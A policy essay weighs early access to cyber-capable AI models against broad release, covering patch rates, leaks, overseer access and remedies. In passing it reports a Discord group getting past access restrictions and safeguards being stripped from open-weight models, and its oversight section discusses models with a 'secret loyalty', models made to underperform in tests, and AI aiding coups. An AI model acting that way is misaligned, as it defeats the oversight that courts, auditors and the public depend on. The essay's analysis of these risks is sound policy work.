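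Anthropic had been much more open about earlier discoveries. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Anthropic researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any live system, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Withholding the methods keeps them from attackers, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the results or looking for related weaknesses.

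The companies have also restricted access to the findings internally. They are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Some of their own researchers may therefore lose abilities they had when the discoveries were made.

Both companies plan to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, and to move their critical systems sooner. They know which algorithms are weak and can use that to decide what to move first, while a bank or hospital has to plan the same work from the NSA's public advice.

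## Should the strongest models go first to accountable users?

If a new model can find security flaws, the organisations that maintain important software can use it to repair them before attackers get anything similar. This argument for a head start has four premises:

- The capability helps both attackers and defenders.
- Defenders can act on what they find before attackers catch up.
- Developers can keep the capability from attackers in the meantime.
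- The benefit is greater than the cost of making everyone else wait.

Courts, legislatures and inspectors have a separate claim to strong models, which depends on whom they oversee.

### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls its version of the head start "differential access". IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes it as promoting access among defenders while limiting access to high-risk capabilities. A developer might promote a low-risk model to everyone, offer a riskier one to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders who can keep it secure.

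Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term in a 2025 report, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that restricting access is only half the strategy. They compare it to a Covid lockdown, which gave countries time but did not remove the need to vaccinate people. Someone also has to choose which defenders to help first, turn the model into tools they can use, and send people to install them.

Among the defenders who could get access first, cloud companies and security firms have the widest reach, because their products protect many customers at once, but an attack on a water or power company could do more immediate harm. Project Glasswing began mainly with technology companies. Many hospitals and utilities could do little with a raw model, since they lack the staff to run it and can't easily interrupt their systems to install patches. Ee and Kraprayoon point to an American government programme that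 is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems.

### Does the capability help both sides?

The evidence for this premise is good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and host a convincing fake bank website. The discovery also allowed the maintainers to fix the flaw.

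It is less clear that defenders needed a restricted model. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos is better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the difference is large.

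Public models can still do much of the work of finding and patching flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Early access therefore helps only with the flaws that the restricted model finds and public models miss.

Attackers and defenders also don't benefit equally. An attacker may need only one working flaw, while defenders have to test every patch in case it breaks something. Ee and Kraprayoon point to the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. They think AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. This makes a head start more desirable but less likely to be long enough.

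### Can defenders act in time?

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix 2 per cent of the remaining flaws each day. After *t* days they have fixed a share of 1 − 0.98^*t*, which is about 45 per cent after 30 days and 84 per cent after 90. The table shows how this share changes with the speed of patching and the length of the head start.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each day | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
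|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 36% |

If the developer plans a 90-day head start for defenders but attackers get the model on day 30, 55 of every 100 flaws are still open instead of 16. Slow patching can leave even more open. If defenders fix only 0.5 per cent of the remaining flaws each day, 64 are still open after the full 90 days, and fixing 84 per cent would take about a year.

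The illustration is optimistic in two ways. First, it ignores the time hospitals take to install a patch, during which they remain unprotected. If installation always takes 30 days, only flaws fixed in the first 60 days are closed by day 90, and the share falls from 84 to 70 per cent. Second, it assumes that defenders fix more flaws per day when they have more to fix, but a team that can repair 20 a day will repair 600 in a month whether the model has found 1,000 or 10,000. However, defenders who fix the worst flaws first reduce the danger faster than these shares suggest.

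Actual patching of open-source software has been slower than 2 per cent a day. By May 22, 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If those reports arrived evenly over the 45 days since Glasswing's launch, the rate was about 0.7 per cent a day. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for flaws of every severity as 97 patched out of 1,596. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw suggests a much faster rate, but it probably covers only completed patches, and quick repairs finish first. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

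Later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on November 2 but only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. The ledger tracks Anthropic's scans of open-source projects and leaves out much of what partners repair in their own code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) mistakenly presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, although Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws.

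The ledger also seems incomplete for open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. Many of the findings may not need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

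The delay still has a drawback. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, some attackers probably can too.

The organisations that received the head start are harder to assess. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based its figures on a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But the 129,000 figure covers only flaws found, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how quickly partners patch them.

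Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. A supporter of Glasswing could reply that maintainers fixed the flaws in time. The count can't settle the dispute, partly because Anthropic had published only about a fifth of its findings.

The second premise therefore seems sound for a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and has staff to fix it. It is doubtful for volunteer maintainers and for hospitals that must wait to install other people's patches. AI-written patches may help, but The Hacker News cites research showing that they can introduce new flaws.

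### Can developers keep the capability from attackers?

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private Discord chat got around Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day the model was announced, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) adds that the group kept its access for weeks while CISA, a federal cyber defence agency, was still waiting for access.

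This was a serious failure, but accountable users kept their head start because only a handful of people had used the accounts and Anthropic could close them. Theft of the weights would be much worse.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that a restricted model makes its users attractive targets. Adding partners increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.1 per cent chance each month of losing control of a login, independently of the others. Over three months, the chance that at least one partner does so is about 14 per cent with 50 partners and 45 per cent with 200. To help more defenders, a developer must accept more of this risk or secure each account better.

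Attackers can also get similar capabilities without breaking into an early-access programme:

- **Resale.** Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to top American models in China.
- **Distillation.** Ee and Kraprayoon consider it very difficult to stop rivals from training on a model's answers.
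- **Competing developers.** Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. One company can't preserve a head start unless its competitors also restrict their models.

Open-weight models probably set the outer limit on how long accountable users' head start can last. In July 2026, UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The estimate came from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. CAISI noted in its assessment of the open model GLM-5.2 that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

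In the illustration, defenders fix more than 90 per cent of flaws in four to seven months at 2 per cent a day, but only 45 to 65 per cent at 0.5 per cent a day. Developers can probably keep the capability from most attackers for some months, and whether that is long enough depends mainly on how fast defenders patch.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 had at first seemed to close the gap with these models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that it matched or exceeded Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least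 one independent benchmark.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained Kimi on the answers of American models, the training data would have included few examples of the cyberattacks that those models refuse to help with. That would explain why Kimi did well on general tests and worse on this one, but whether Moonshot trained it this way is a guess.

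Two findings make the gap less reassuring. Kimi completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though a real company might notice the failures. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also found the model much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's test suites. The leading closed models began to solve its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi has now done so too.

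### Is the delay worth its cost?

Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricted access, acknowledge that it can delay lifesaving innovations, make developers' claims harder to verify, and divide organisations into those with access and those without. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle makes the last point more forcefully in *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (Help Net Security). She argues that security teams depend on the same capabilities that worry policymakers, so restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

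Developers can reduce what the public loses by giving it a filtered version, as Anthropic did with Fable. The remaining loss is mostly in work that resembles an attack. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for users outside Anthropic's verification programme, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for users approved to carry out test attacks. For that last group, the model completed 34 tasks. A company that wants to test its own network by attacking it therefore loses a great deal of the model's help if it lacks approval for test attacks.

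Users with the same permission can still have unequal access, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). The credits cover use of the model but not the maintainers' time, which seems to be the scarcer resource.

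Each extra day of waiting also brings less benefit. If defenders fix 2 per cent of the remaining flaws each day, they fix two of every 100 original flaws on the first day, about 1.1 on the thirtieth and 0.3 on the ninetieth. People waiting for access lose roughly as much on the last day as on the first. A short head start is therefore much easier to justify than a restriction with no end date.

Nobody has measured the benefits and drawbacks on the same scale, so supporters and critics can both be reasonable. A critic who thinks public models already find most flaws will see little reason to wait. A supporter can point out that waiting a month does modest harm, while a widely exploited flaw in shared software could do very great damage. On present evidence, restricting access to a model's hacking ability for weeks or a few months seems justified when the recipients are actually repairing software.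 The argument does not justify withholding the model's unrelated abilities.

Ee and Kraprayoon expect similar head starts to matter in other fields, including biology. The second premise would be much harder to satisfy in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing software.

### Should overseers have equally capable models?

A different argument draws on *AI-enabled coups*, in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider future AI that is superhuman at military research, strategy, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such systems, different groups could keep one another in check. They expect access to become concentrated instead. Rising costs may leave only a few developers, which will use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Within those companies, executives may get unrestricted versions that most employees do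 not have.

A lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, four months of software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company with that lead could have capabilities that no outside auditor could match.

One danger is a "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve an institution but works for one person. Auditors might miss it because their own AI is weaker, or because the company denies them access to the model's internals or training data. The model's owner could also instruct it to underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

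If this is right, the institutions that restrain power need comparable models. A court may have to check whether an AI surveillance system stayed within a warrant. A legislature's investigators may have to examine millions of decisions by an agency's AI agents, and an inspector may have to look for a secret loyalty in a developer's model. The scale of the work is already a problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to use OpenAI's own model to read the transcripts.

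For this purpose, overseers need access for as long as the organisation they oversee has an advantage, whether or not attackers have caught up, but they don't need a head start. They also need independence from the developer, because an inspector who relies entirely on the developer's model has to trust that it doesn't share the loyalty the inspector is looking for. A model from a competitor would be a useful second check.

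A sceptic can object that this danger is hypothetical. Davidson and colleagues themselves thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected. Overseers also need more than equal capability. An inspector with full records and a somewhat weaker model might learn much more than a court that has the best model but no power to demand records. For now, the case is stronger for giving overseers a model capable enough to read and test what they oversee than for always giving them the most capable one.

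**State access can also concentrate power.** Davidson and colleagues warn that heads of state and military leaders may demand unrestricted models on national security grounds, and that a government that merged AI development into a single project could gain a lead of many years. Officials and soldiers have sometimes stopped a leader by refusing unlawful orders, but AI systems loyal to that leader would not refuse. Giving the best models to the government as a whole could therefore strengthen the people whom courts and legislatures are supposed to restrain.

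Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who support a larger government role, point out that the government has information that companies lack when choosing partners, including classified intelligence about threats and knowledge of which systems its own agencies depend on. They want federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators to have secure access to current and future models, mainly to repair software and defend networks.

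It matters which part of the state gets access. The executive order of June 2026 works through executive agencies. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take charge, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). That would make oversight more open, but the agency would still belong to the executive branch. Courts and legislatures would need their own access, with budgets and usage records that the executive does not control. Otherwise a president could cut off an investigation or read the investigators' questions.

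### Small firms and excluded countries

Small organisations benefit even from restricted models they can't use. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used library, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a local hospital may run software no partner examines, and a small security firm may lose customers to a competitor with early access.

Nolan reports that smaller AI developers fear the government's unpublished framework will push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers some regulatory obstacles. Overall, the framework could either increase or reduce competition.

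Foreign defenders face another disadvantage. Even after Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms of access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that American programmes should include allies because important parts of the world's digital infrastructure lie outside the United States.

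Countries that are not allies may see early access as a threat. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure in an official article. Chen has an obvious political interest in this claim, but the concern is not absurd. A model that finds flaws in a product used in both countries can help an American company fix them or an American agency exploit them, and China can't verify which is happening. An excluded country therefore has a stronger reason to develop or copy such a model, which could shorten the head start that early access provides.

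### Favouritism and capture

No public evidence shows that American officials have chosen an early-access partner as a political favour. But while the framework and the list of trusted partners remain secret, outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism, and an honest official couldn't easily disprove an accusation of it. Anthropic's public quarrel with the administration makes suspicion more likely.

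Nolan quotes two critics of the secrecy with opposing views on regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours lighter rules, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what's in it.

Capture happens more slowly, as the organisations a gatekeeper is supposed to control gain influence over its decisions. Companies with early access have a commercial reason to want restrictions to last. Large developers can help write conditions that suit their own security systems, and officials who depend on a developer's best model may be reluctant to penalise that developer. These incentives exist whether the government or the developer chooses the partners, though a developer at least has competitors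 that may choose differently.

David Sacks objects more broadly to government control because other countries won't follow American rules. After Kimi K3's release, he warned, "This is how you lose the AI race". The later tests weaken that example for cyber capabilities, where Kimi was well behind. But a long approval process could still hold back American defenders without slowing anyone else.

### Comparing the remedies

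| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can prepare, and outsiders can spot unexplained exceptions | The criteria may still favour large companies |
| Appeal | A different person can correct a mistaken refusal | The head start may end before the decision |
| Expiry date | Limits both the cost of delay and the partners' advantage | The date may arrive before the patches do |
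| Recorded use | Helps to trace leaks and misuse | The records may reveal unpatched flaws |
| Several gatekeepers | No single company or official controls access | More refusals or more leaks, depending on the rule |

Publishing the criteria for access is probably the easiest remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish descriptions of their access tiers, and the government could publish its own conditions. The criteria should give weight to what an applicant will do with the model. A firm that maintains one important library and can repair it within a week may deserve access before a large company with a long backlog.

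An appeal has to be fast. If a refused applicant wins after 60 days of a 90-day head start, the other defenders in the 2 per cent illustration will already have fixed 70 per cent of the flaws. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would help in the most urgent cases. It would give qualified defenders verified, logged and auditable access, and let the government admit more of them quickly during a major incident.

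An expiry date works best if the gatekeeper must justify any extension with figures. Partners could report how many serious flaws they had found, fixed and left open, without describing them. Another month might be worthwhile if they were still patching flaws at a good rate. If patching had stalled, an extension would protect few people, and the developer would do better to fund maintainers. Expiry dates suit early-access programmes but not overseers' access, because overseers have a continuing need for it.

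Usage records would have helped Anthropic trace the Discord group, but a complete record of partners' work is also a list of weaknesses that a thief could steal. The developer could keep the full record for a limited time and give an outside reviewer only what they need to check who used the model and for what general purpose. A court or legislature should hold its own records, so that a developer or government department under investigation can't read them.

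The effect of having several gatekeepers depends on how they combine their decisions. Suppose each of two gatekeepers independently admits 1 per cent of malicious applicants and refuses 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If both must agree, only 0.01 per cent of malicious applicants get in, but 19 per cent of legitimate ones are refused. If either can approve, about 2 per cent of malicious applicants get in and only 1 per cent of legitimate ones are refused. Requiring both makes sense for the least restricted models, where one mistake could do great harm. For filtered models that mainly help with repairs, approval from either should be enough, and a small firm that one gatekeeper disliked could still go to the other.
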